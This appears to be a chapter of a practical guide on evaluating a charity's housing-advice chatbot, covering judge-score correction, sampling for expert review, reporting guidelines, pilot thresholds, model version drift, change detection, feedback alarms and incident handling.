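### Correcting the judge's score

Once the charity knows how often its judge is wrong, it can adjust the judge's total. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give a formula that epidemiologists have used since 1978 for imperfect medical tests:

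True share correct = (share the judge passes + c − 1) ÷ (s + c − 1)

Here s is the share of correct answers that the judge passes, and c is the share of incorrect answers that it catches. Suppose the judge passes 90% of answers, with s = 0.95 and c = 0.70. The corrected figure is (0.90 + 0.70 − 1) ÷ (0.95 + 0.70 − 1) = 0.60 ÷ 0.65, or about 92%. The raw score is slightly too low because most answers are correct, so the judge rejects more correct answers by mistake than it passes incorrect ones. When most answers are wrong, the raw score is too high.

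Lee and colleagues show that the correction still works when the mix of right and wrong answers in the experts' sample differs from that in the log. So the charity can use its enriched sample here too, as long as the planted errors are about as hard for the judge to detect as real ones.

The formula is much less useful for rare dangers. Suppose 0.2% of answers are dangerous, and the judge catches 90% of those but wrongly flags 1% of safe answers. Most of its flags will be false alarms. If the real false-alarm rate were 1.2% and the charity had measured it as 1%, the corrected estimate would be about 0.4%, twice the true rate of dangerous answers. For rare dangers, people have to read the flagged answers.

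Developers also have to read some of the unflagged conversations. In *Catching One in Five*, Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) studied their company's ordering chatbot for a Singapore coffee brand. In one set of 100 test conversations, the automated pass-or-fail check flagged nothing, but people who read the transcripts confirmed 23 distinct defects. In a set of 220 conversations, the LLM judge recorded a suspected bug in 125, but its scoring form had only three categories, so it filed 113 of 114 notes about orders and shopping carts under "brand voice". The pass-or-fail check did not use the judge's scores and responded only to crashes and a few fixed rules. A developer who saw "0 failures" could not have estimated the true number of defects by adjusting that count.

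### A two-part sample

Reviewers can get a usable estimate with a reasonable amount of work by reading every answer that software flags and a random sample of the rest. If the charity's log holds 6,000 answers and its software flags 200, they would read those 200 and a random sample of the other 5,800.

| Part of the log | Answers | Reviewed | Bad answers found | Estimated bad answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
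| Flagged | 200 | 200 | 40 | 40 |
| Unflagged | 5,800 | 290 | 2 | 2 × 20 = 40 |
| Total | 6,000 | 490 | 42 | 80 (1.3%) |

The lawyers read one in twenty of the unflagged answers, so each bad one they find there counts as twenty. Dividing 42 by the 490 reviewed answers gives 8.6%, which is much too high because the lawyers deliberately read the worst part of the log. Counting only the 40 flagged cases assumes that the software missed nothing and gives 0.7%, which is much too low.

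The lawyers read every flagged answer, so the count of bad answers in that group has no sampling error. For the 5,800 unflagged answers, finding 2 bad ones in a sample of 290 is compatible with a rate from 0.08% to 2.5%, or about 5 to 143 bad answers. Adding the 40 bad answers that were flagged gives a total of 45 to 183, so the overall rate is between roughly 0.7% and 3%.

To narrow the range, the charity should spend its money on having the lawyers read more unflagged answers. If they had read 1,160 and found 8 bad ones, the estimate would still be 80, but the range would shrink to between about 1% and 2%.

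The same sample also tests the flags. They caught 40 of an estimated 80 bad answers, or half, though the true share could be anywhere from about 22% to 89%.

### Frameworks and reporting guidelines

A small organisation can use existing guidance. The Agency Fund, which supports technology for social programmes, first developed a four-level framework for AI in that field. The Center for Global Development's *Generative AI Evaluation Playbook* (2026) sets out a minimum for each level.

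| Level | Question | Minimum evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Model | Does the AI system perform as intended? | 30 to 50 test items, expert review, at least one safety measure, and pass marks set before release |
| 2. Product | Do people use it and come back? | Automatic records of first and repeated use, conversations with users, and a randomised test of improvements |
| 3. User | Does it change what people think, feel or do? | One behavioural measure, a short self-report, an early warning of harm, and a check against events outside the app |
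| 4. Impact | Does it improve lives? | A comparison group, a large enough sample, controlled versions of the product, and a record of costs |

Two of these minimums are a poor fit for the tenants' chatbot. Even if none of the answers to fifty test items were dangerous, the true rate of dangerous answers could still be about 6%. Repeated use is also a strange goal for a service that ideally answers a tenant's question the first time.

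The framework's supporters disagree about when to measure impact. J-PAL's *An AI evaluation framework for the development sector* advises funders to match their demands to the product's stage and not to ask for impact evaluations too early. IDinsight's *Adapting evaluation strategies in the era of generative AI* recommends checking that the product works, estimating its impact straight away, and then relying on quicker tests until enough has changed to justify another trial. IDinsight's order suits an organisation with thousands of users, because it gives later tests a baseline. With 300 users, the charity couldn't detect any plausible effect on evictions, so J-PAL's advice fits it better.

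Medical researchers also have reporting guidelines, which list what a published study must disclose. DECIDE-AI, one of these guidelines, covers the first small studies of AI decision support with real patients. According to *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence in Medicine*, it focuses on clinical usefulness, safety, how people work with the system, and preparation for larger trials. Its checklist, which *AI for glaucoma, Are we reporting well?* reprints, has 17 items specific to AI and 10 general ones. For example, authors must identify the study as an early evaluation and describe the intended users and where the system fits into care.

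CHART covers studies that put health questions to a chatbot and evaluate its answers. Huo, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Reporting guideline for Chatbot Health Advice studies*, developed it after reviewing 137 such studies, fewer than 40% of which reported basics such as the date of the questions. CHART has 12 items with 39 parts. Authors must give the following, among other things:

- the model's name and version, and the dates and places of the queries
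- all prompts and responses
- the standard for a correct answer
- who scored the answers, and whether they knew which chatbot had written them
- how the researchers chose the sample size
- any harmful or misleading responses
- funding and conflicts of interest

CHART does not cover randomised trials or studies that follow patients over time, which need other guidelines as well. Huo and colleagues also stress that it is not a tool for judging quality. A study can report all 39 parts and still have a weak design. For example, Wilhelmi and colleagues reported their study under CHART, but its design was still weak because the validation sample wasn't enriched with dangerous answers.

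### A plan for the tenants' chatbot

Suppose the charity can afford a three-month pilot with 300 tenants. It writes its plan before the first tenant logs on and gives its trustees a dated copy, so that nobody can quietly change the targets later.

| Claim | Measure | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Tenants can use it | Ten observed tenants, in two rounds of five; SUS from 100 tenants chosen at random | All five in the second round can say what to do and by when; average SUS of at least 68 |
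| Its answers are correct | Two housing lawyers score a two-part sample | At least 90% fully correct |
| It helps tenants decide | An invented eviction case, solved with the chatbot or with web search | The whole 95% interval for the difference favours the chatbot |
| It is safe enough to continue | Tests before launch, the lawyers' review, follow-up calls and incident reports | Upper limit for dangerous answers below 2% |
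| It prevents evictions | None | The charity will not make this claim |

There is no standard table of these thresholds. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* argues that no single level of accuracy is enough for every use, and that the evidence required depends on how bad an error would be, whether anyone could reverse it, and the alternatives. A 2% limit would be reckless for a chatbot that sets drug doses, and is defensible here only because the pilot is short, advisers are watching, and tenants would otherwise rely mostly on web searches.

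Before launch, the lawyers write 100 questions where a wrong answer could lead to someone losing their home, and 50 ordinary ones. The chatbot must give no dangerous answers to the 100, which would suggest that the true rate of dangerous answers to such questions is below about 3%. If it fails, the charity fixes the fault and writes new questions, because passing the old ones may only show that those particular faults were repaired.

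In the decision test, a lottery at sign-up assigns tenants to solve the invented case with either the chatbot or web search. Everyone can use the chatbot afterwards. Tenants who already have court papers skip the test and get the helpline number immediately. If 40 tenants skip it, 130 remain in each group, which gives a 74% chance of detecting a rise in correct decisions from 60% to 75%. That is slightly below the usual 80%, but acceptable for a pilot.

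If each tenant asks about four questions, the log will hold about 1,200 answers. The software flags any that mention court papers, lockouts or dates, along with any that users report. If it flags 150, the lawyers score all of those and 200 of the other 1,050. Both lawyers score each answer, which at five minutes apiece takes about 58 hours in total and is probably the largest cost in the plan. One dangerous answer among the 200 would be enough to miss the 2% limit.

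A month after each tenant's first question, someone from outside the charity phones all 40 tenants with court papers and a random 60 of the others to ask what happened. Thumbs ratings and comments have no threshold and go to the staff who fix faults.

The charity also fixes its stopping rules:

1. Only 30 tenants get access in the first fortnight, and an adviser reads every answer they receive on the same day.
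2. The charity pauses the chatbot whenever a dangerous answer reaches a tenant, finds everyone else who received the same advice, and restarts only after testing the repair.
3. It ends the pilot if it can't explain a dangerous answer, or if the same fault returns after a repair.
4. It pauses if nobody is available to read flagged answers within one working day.
5. It does not stop early because the results look good, since an early lead is often luck.

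Suppose the pilot ends with 110 of 120 thumbs ratings (92%) favourable. In the decision test, 99 of 130 tenants in the chatbot group chose the right next step, compared with 79 of 130 in the search group. The lawyers found one dangerous answer among the flagged ones, which led to a three-day pause, and none among the 200 others. After weighting, they judged 88% of answers fully correct. The charity could write up these results in two ways.

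| Overstated | Honest |
|---|---|
| "Our chatbot helps tenants make better decisions." | "In an invented eviction case, 76% of tenants assigned to the chatbot chose the right next step, compared with 61% assigned to web search (a difference of 15 percentage points, 95% interval 4 to 27)." |
| "It is 92% accurate." | "Lawyers judged about 88% of its answers fully correct, which missed our target of 90%." |
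| "It is safe, and no tenant reported any harm." | "Lawyers found one dangerous answer among the 350 they checked, so up to about 1.4% of all answers may have been dangerous." |
| "It keeps people in their homes." | "We did not measure whether it prevents evictions." |

The first overstated sentence is the closest to the truth, but it omits what the chatbot was better than and that the case was invented. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends wording like the honest version, which includes what people were assigned to and the size of the effect with its interval. The second overstated sentence presents the share of favourable ratings as a measure of accuracy. After seeing 88%, the charity will be tempted to decide that 85% was always good enough. The trustees have a dated copy of the plan to prevent this.

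## Keeping the evidence current after release

The charity found that about 88% of its chatbot's answers during the pilot were fully correct. Strictly, this figure applies only to the model version, system prompt, documents, filters and group of users in that pilot. If any of these changes, the figure may no longer be right.

Changes in a chatbot's documents and users are easy to overlook. According to DSIT, GOV.UK Chat's search index takes in government pages as departments publish or update them, so its documents can change every day without anyone changing the chatbot itself. A chatbot that did well with tenants who volunteered for a pilot may do worse with people a court refers to it.

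The software around the model can matter a great deal. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) had a language model play a troubled user in long conversations with ChatGPT-4o, some through the ChatGPT website and others through the API. The website version referred the user to outside help about 40 times as often as the API version. The researchers assumed from OpenAI's documentation that both used the same underlying model. If so, the difference came from what OpenAI had added around it.

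### Pinned versions and moving names

Developers can often choose between pinned and moving model names. A pinned name, such as claude-sonnet-4-20250514, refers to one dated version. A moving name, such as gpt-5-chat-latest, refers to whichever version the provider currently assigns to it. Kirgis and colleagues tested gpt-5-chat-latest through the API twice, two months apart, and found that its behaviour had completely reversed. A developer using that name would have had a different chatbot without changing any code.

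*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) showed early on that versions of the same model can differ substantially. The researchers asked the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 whether each of 1,000 numbers was prime. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0% to 51.1%, while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6% to 76.2%.

The prompt told the models to reason step by step. GPT-4's March version did so, in replies averaging 638 characters. The June version mostly just answered "No", and called almost every number composite. Half the numbers were prime, so calling every number composite would score about 50%. The instruction to reason raised the March version's accuracy by 24 points and the June version's by almost nothing.

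This is better evidence that upgrading is risky than that models change secretly, although it is often cited as proof of secret changes. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) points out that the two versions were openly different. A system prompt that works on one version may fail on the next, even if the new version is better at most other things.

Pinning only postpones that risk, because providers retire old versions. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* shows that developers using Claude Sonnet 4, the model in GOV.UK Chat's app pilot, got notice on 14 April 2026 and lost access on 15 June. According to AWS's *Claude Sonnet 4*, the model remained available until 14 October on Amazon's Bedrock platform, which GOV.UK Chat uses. AWS gives six months' notice for most models on Bedrock but only 45 days for some. If the charity's lawyers need three months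 to test a replacement, they may have to start before any notice arrives.

### Detecting unannounced changes

Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues also looked for changes that providers had not announced. Every hour for more than four months, they sent the letter "x" to 189 endpoints (an endpoint is one model as served by one company) and recorded the probabilities of different first words in the reply. These probabilities vary slightly between identical requests, so the researchers counted only changes far larger than an endpoint's usual variation.

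The researchers found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in open-weight models, which any company can host. They found none on OpenAI's own 19 endpoints, but they did find one in GPT-4o on Microsoft's Azure. When they asked some hosts about earlier suspected changes, two declined to give details and two did not reply. The method can't show what changed or whether the answers got worse, and most APIs don't return the probabilities it needs.

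In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) present a later method that needs only the model's replies. They search for prompts where the model is almost equally likely to begin its reply with either of two words, because even a tiny change to the model will shift it towards one of them. They monitored 53 endpoints for 23 days and found lasting changes in eight. One change matched a public notice from the host, Together AI, which had redirected requests for one Mistral model to an entirely different model. Hourly checks would cost about 50 cents per endpoint per year.

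*You've Changed* (2025) proposes a test that a developer can run on text it already collects. The test compares simple features of two batches of replies, such as their length and the share of long words. The charity should use replies to the same questions each time, since a change in what tenants ask would also change the replies.

### Three faults in Claude

A pinned model can also get worse because of a fault in the computers that run it. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes three such faults, which overlapped in August and September 2025.

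The first fault began on 5 August and sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to the wrong servers. It affected 0.8% of requests at first, but a routine change on 29 August made it much worse, and it affected 16% in the worst hour. The second fault occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into replies to English questions. The third sometimes removed the most likely next word from the model's options.

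Users noticed the problem before Anthropic did. In early August, the company found the first complaints hard to tell from the usual ones. By late August, they were so frequent and persistent that it opened an investigation. Its benchmarks, safety tests and trial releases to small groups had missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. User reports about Claude Opus 3 that fitted the third fault also prompted one of the last repairs.

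The complaints did not reveal the causes, though. Different users had different symptoms, and when complaints jumped on 29 August, Anthropic did not immediately connect them with that day's change. Its privacy rules also limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not submitted as feedback. Anthropic has since developed more sensitive tests and said it would run them continuously on its live systems.

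The charity's users probably couldn't have alerted it to this problem. If 0.8% of replies were faulty and tenants rated 400 replies a week, only about three of those would be faulty. Anthropic had millions of users and still took weeks to recognise the pattern.

### A routine for every change

The charity's first defence is a regression test, which means asking a fixed set of questions again after every change and comparing the answers with the expected ones. GDS has built a tool for this, *govuk chat evaluation*. The charity should rerun the 150 questions its lawyers wrote before the pilot whenever it changes the model, system prompt, documents or filters. It should also rerun them once a week, in case the provider has changed something.

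A higher total score can hide a serious new error. Suppose a new model raises the score from 140 to 144 out of 150 by correcting six old mistakes and making two new ones. If one of the new mistakes is telling tenants they have 28 days to answer court papers when they have 14, the charity should not release the model. So someone has to read every answer that went from right to wrong.

Some answers will differ even if nothing has changed. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Chen et al., 2026) reports that when the same version was asked again, its answers disagreed at rates of 2.8% and 7.0%. The charity should therefore ask its riskiest questions several times. If the chatbot gets a question wrong one time in five, asking once has a 20% chance of revealing the problem, while asking ten times has an 89% chance (1 − 0.8¹⁰).

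Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* reports a larger exercise of this kind. The British fact-checking charity asked leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks and scored the answers to 22 of the questions by hand. Many answers were reliable, but some presented outdated information as current, and a few chatbots were clearly inconsistent. The tenants' charity also has to keep its expected answers current. If the notice period changes and the test still expects the old one, a correct answer will be marked wrong.

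Fixed questions also become less like the ones people ask, because a new law or a new trick by landlords will bring questions that nobody thought of before launch. So the charity's lawyers should score a fresh random sample of real conversations each month, along with those the software flags. If they read 100 random answers a month and find nothing dangerous, the upper limit on the rate of dangerous answers is about 3% for each month. After a year of such results the limit would be 0.25%, but only if the configuration had stayed the same, because the count starts again after a change of model.

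### Feedback as an alarm

Between reviews, the charity can use thumbs ratings as an alarm. Suppose tenants usually dislike 7% of the answers they rate, much like the patients who used the German rheumatology chatbots, and give 400 ratings a week. The standard error, which measures how much the weekly rate varies by chance, is:

√(0.07 × 0.93 ÷ 400) = 0.0128, or about 1.3 percentage points

Three standard errors above 7% is about 10.8%. The charity would normally see 28 dislikes a week, and 44 or more would set off the alarm. If nothing had changed, that would happen by chance about once in nine years.

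That assumes independent ratings. With five ratings per tenant, correlated at 0.3 as in the earlier example, the limit should be about 12.7%. Counting each tenant once a week avoids the problem.

The alarm is good at detecting large changes. If the true dislike rate rose to 12%, it would go off in about three weeks out of four. If the rate rose only to 9%, it would go off in about one week in ten. An alarm based on a four-week average would have a lower threshold, about 8.9%, so it would detect the smaller rise sooner.

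A sudden fall below about 3.2% also deserves attention, because the thumbs-down button may have broken or a new system prompt may have made the chatbot more flattering.

No setting will make the alarm detect errors that users don't notice, such as the old two-week rule.

### When different people give the ratings

The dislike rate can also change because different people are rating the answers. Suppose tenants who reach the chatbot through the charity's website dislike 4% of answers, while those who follow a link on the council's eviction page have harder problems and dislike 14%.

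| Week | Ratings from website users | Ratings from council users | Overall dislike rate | Alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 280, with 4% dislikes | 120, with 14% dislikes | 7.0% | No |
| Council promotes its link | 120, with 4% dislikes | 280, with 14% dislikes | 11.0% | Yes |
| Council hides its link, and answers get worse | 360, with 8% dislikes | 40, with 28% dislikes | 10.0% | No |

In the second week, the alarm goes off although neither group has become less satisfied. In the third, both groups dislike twice as many answers as usual, but the alarm doesn't go off because most of the less satisfied group has left.

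Tracking each group separately solves both problems. The limit for 360 ratings from website users is about 7.1%, so their 8% would trigger an alarm. The charity should also track how many users rate answers, and what share of all users that is, because moving or enlarging the button can change who presses it. A dated list of every change, including changes to the website, would help staff explain a jump. Without one, they could easily miss a connection, as Anthropic did on 29 August.

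### GOV.UK Chat since its launch

In the quiet weeks before GOV.UK Chat's official launch in May 2026, the Government Digital Service watched how people used it and checked that the safety measures worked. By the launch, the chatbot had handled more than 15,000 questions, most often about tax, driving and transport, and benefits.

GDS monitors the chatbot much as the charity would. GDS says its team tests changes against set questions and answers, experts read the logs, and software monitors the live service and flags possible safety or quality problems to people.

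Outsiders can learn little from this about how well the live chatbot is performing. At launch, the Government Digital Service (GDS) reported only that the chatbot's performance matched that of the recent pilot. GDS's *Designing GOV.UK Chat for the GOV.UK app* (2026), published in August, describes design changes and plans to learn from real conversations, but gives no figures for accuracy, satisfaction or incidents.

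DSIT's public record of the system dates from October 2025 and describes the app pilot. Bedrock no longer offers the model used in the pilot, so GDS must have replaced it, and the 90% accuracy GDS reported in March may not apply to the current version. The record includes an email address, but no scale for grading incidents and no rule for pausing the service. GDS may well have both internally. If it published them, along with a dated accuracy figure for each new model, the chatbot would be much easier to judge.

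### An incident channel

After the pilot, the charity needs a permanent way to handle reports of harm. Tenants, their relatives, housing advisers, court staff and outside researchers should be able to report an answer by telephone as well as online. Someone on duty then grades each report by the harm the answer could have caused, so a wrong deadline is just as serious even if the tenant checked it and caught the error.

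| Grade | Example | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Severe | A tenant with court papers gets the wrong deadline | Ring her immediately, stop answers on that subject and search the log the same day |
| Moderate | A tenant gets the wrong figure for a deposit she can still reclaim | Correct the advice within a working day, then repair and retest |
| Minor | A link leads to the wrong leaflet | Repair it in the weekly review |

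If staff are unsure which grade applies, they should choose the higher one. They can often pause part of the service, for example by sending every question about court papers to the helpline. If they can't tell which answers are affected, they should pause all of it. The person on duty should be able to pause some or all of the service without permission, but restarting it should require a second person and a passed regression test. Staff then add a test question for every confirmed error.

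The charity has to fix most incidents itself. For example, only the charity can remove an old leaflet from its documents. It should tell the provider when the fault seems to lie in the model or its servers, such as when text is garbled or answers change overnight although the charity has changed nothing. The report should include the model version, the time, the full package the software sent and the reply. Staff should first try to reproduce the fault with invented details, so that they don't send a tenant's story to another company.

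### Legal and contractual duties

Some of this work may be compulsory, because providers' usage policies form part of the contract for using an API. Anthropic's policy, revised in September 2025, treats legal and medical advice to consumers as high-risk. A qualified professional must review such advice before it reaches the person, and the developer must disclose that it uses AI. A chatbot that replies in seconds can't easily meet the review requirement. OpenAI's October 2025 policy forbids tailored legal or medical advice without appropriate involvement by a licensed professional. The charity should check the current wording and ask its provider in writing whether it can offer general information with advisers on call.

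A health chatbot may be a medical device. In the EU and the UK, this depends largely on whether its maker intends it for purposes such as diagnosing or treating disease. If it is a medical device, the maker must monitor it after release and report serious incidents to the regulator. The British rules may soon change. MHRA's *Government backs recommendations of NHS doctors-led AI Commission* (2026) reports that ministers have backed an independent commission's recommendations in full.

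The EU's AI Act also requires monitoring and incident reports for high-risk systems. After a postponement, these duties start on 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists, such as deciding who gets public benefits, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules, including many medical devices. A chatbot that only explains housing law to tenants is probably not high-risk. If it were, the Act would normally treat the charity as its "provider", because the charity offers it under its own name. The charity could not then leave these duties to the company that hosts the model.
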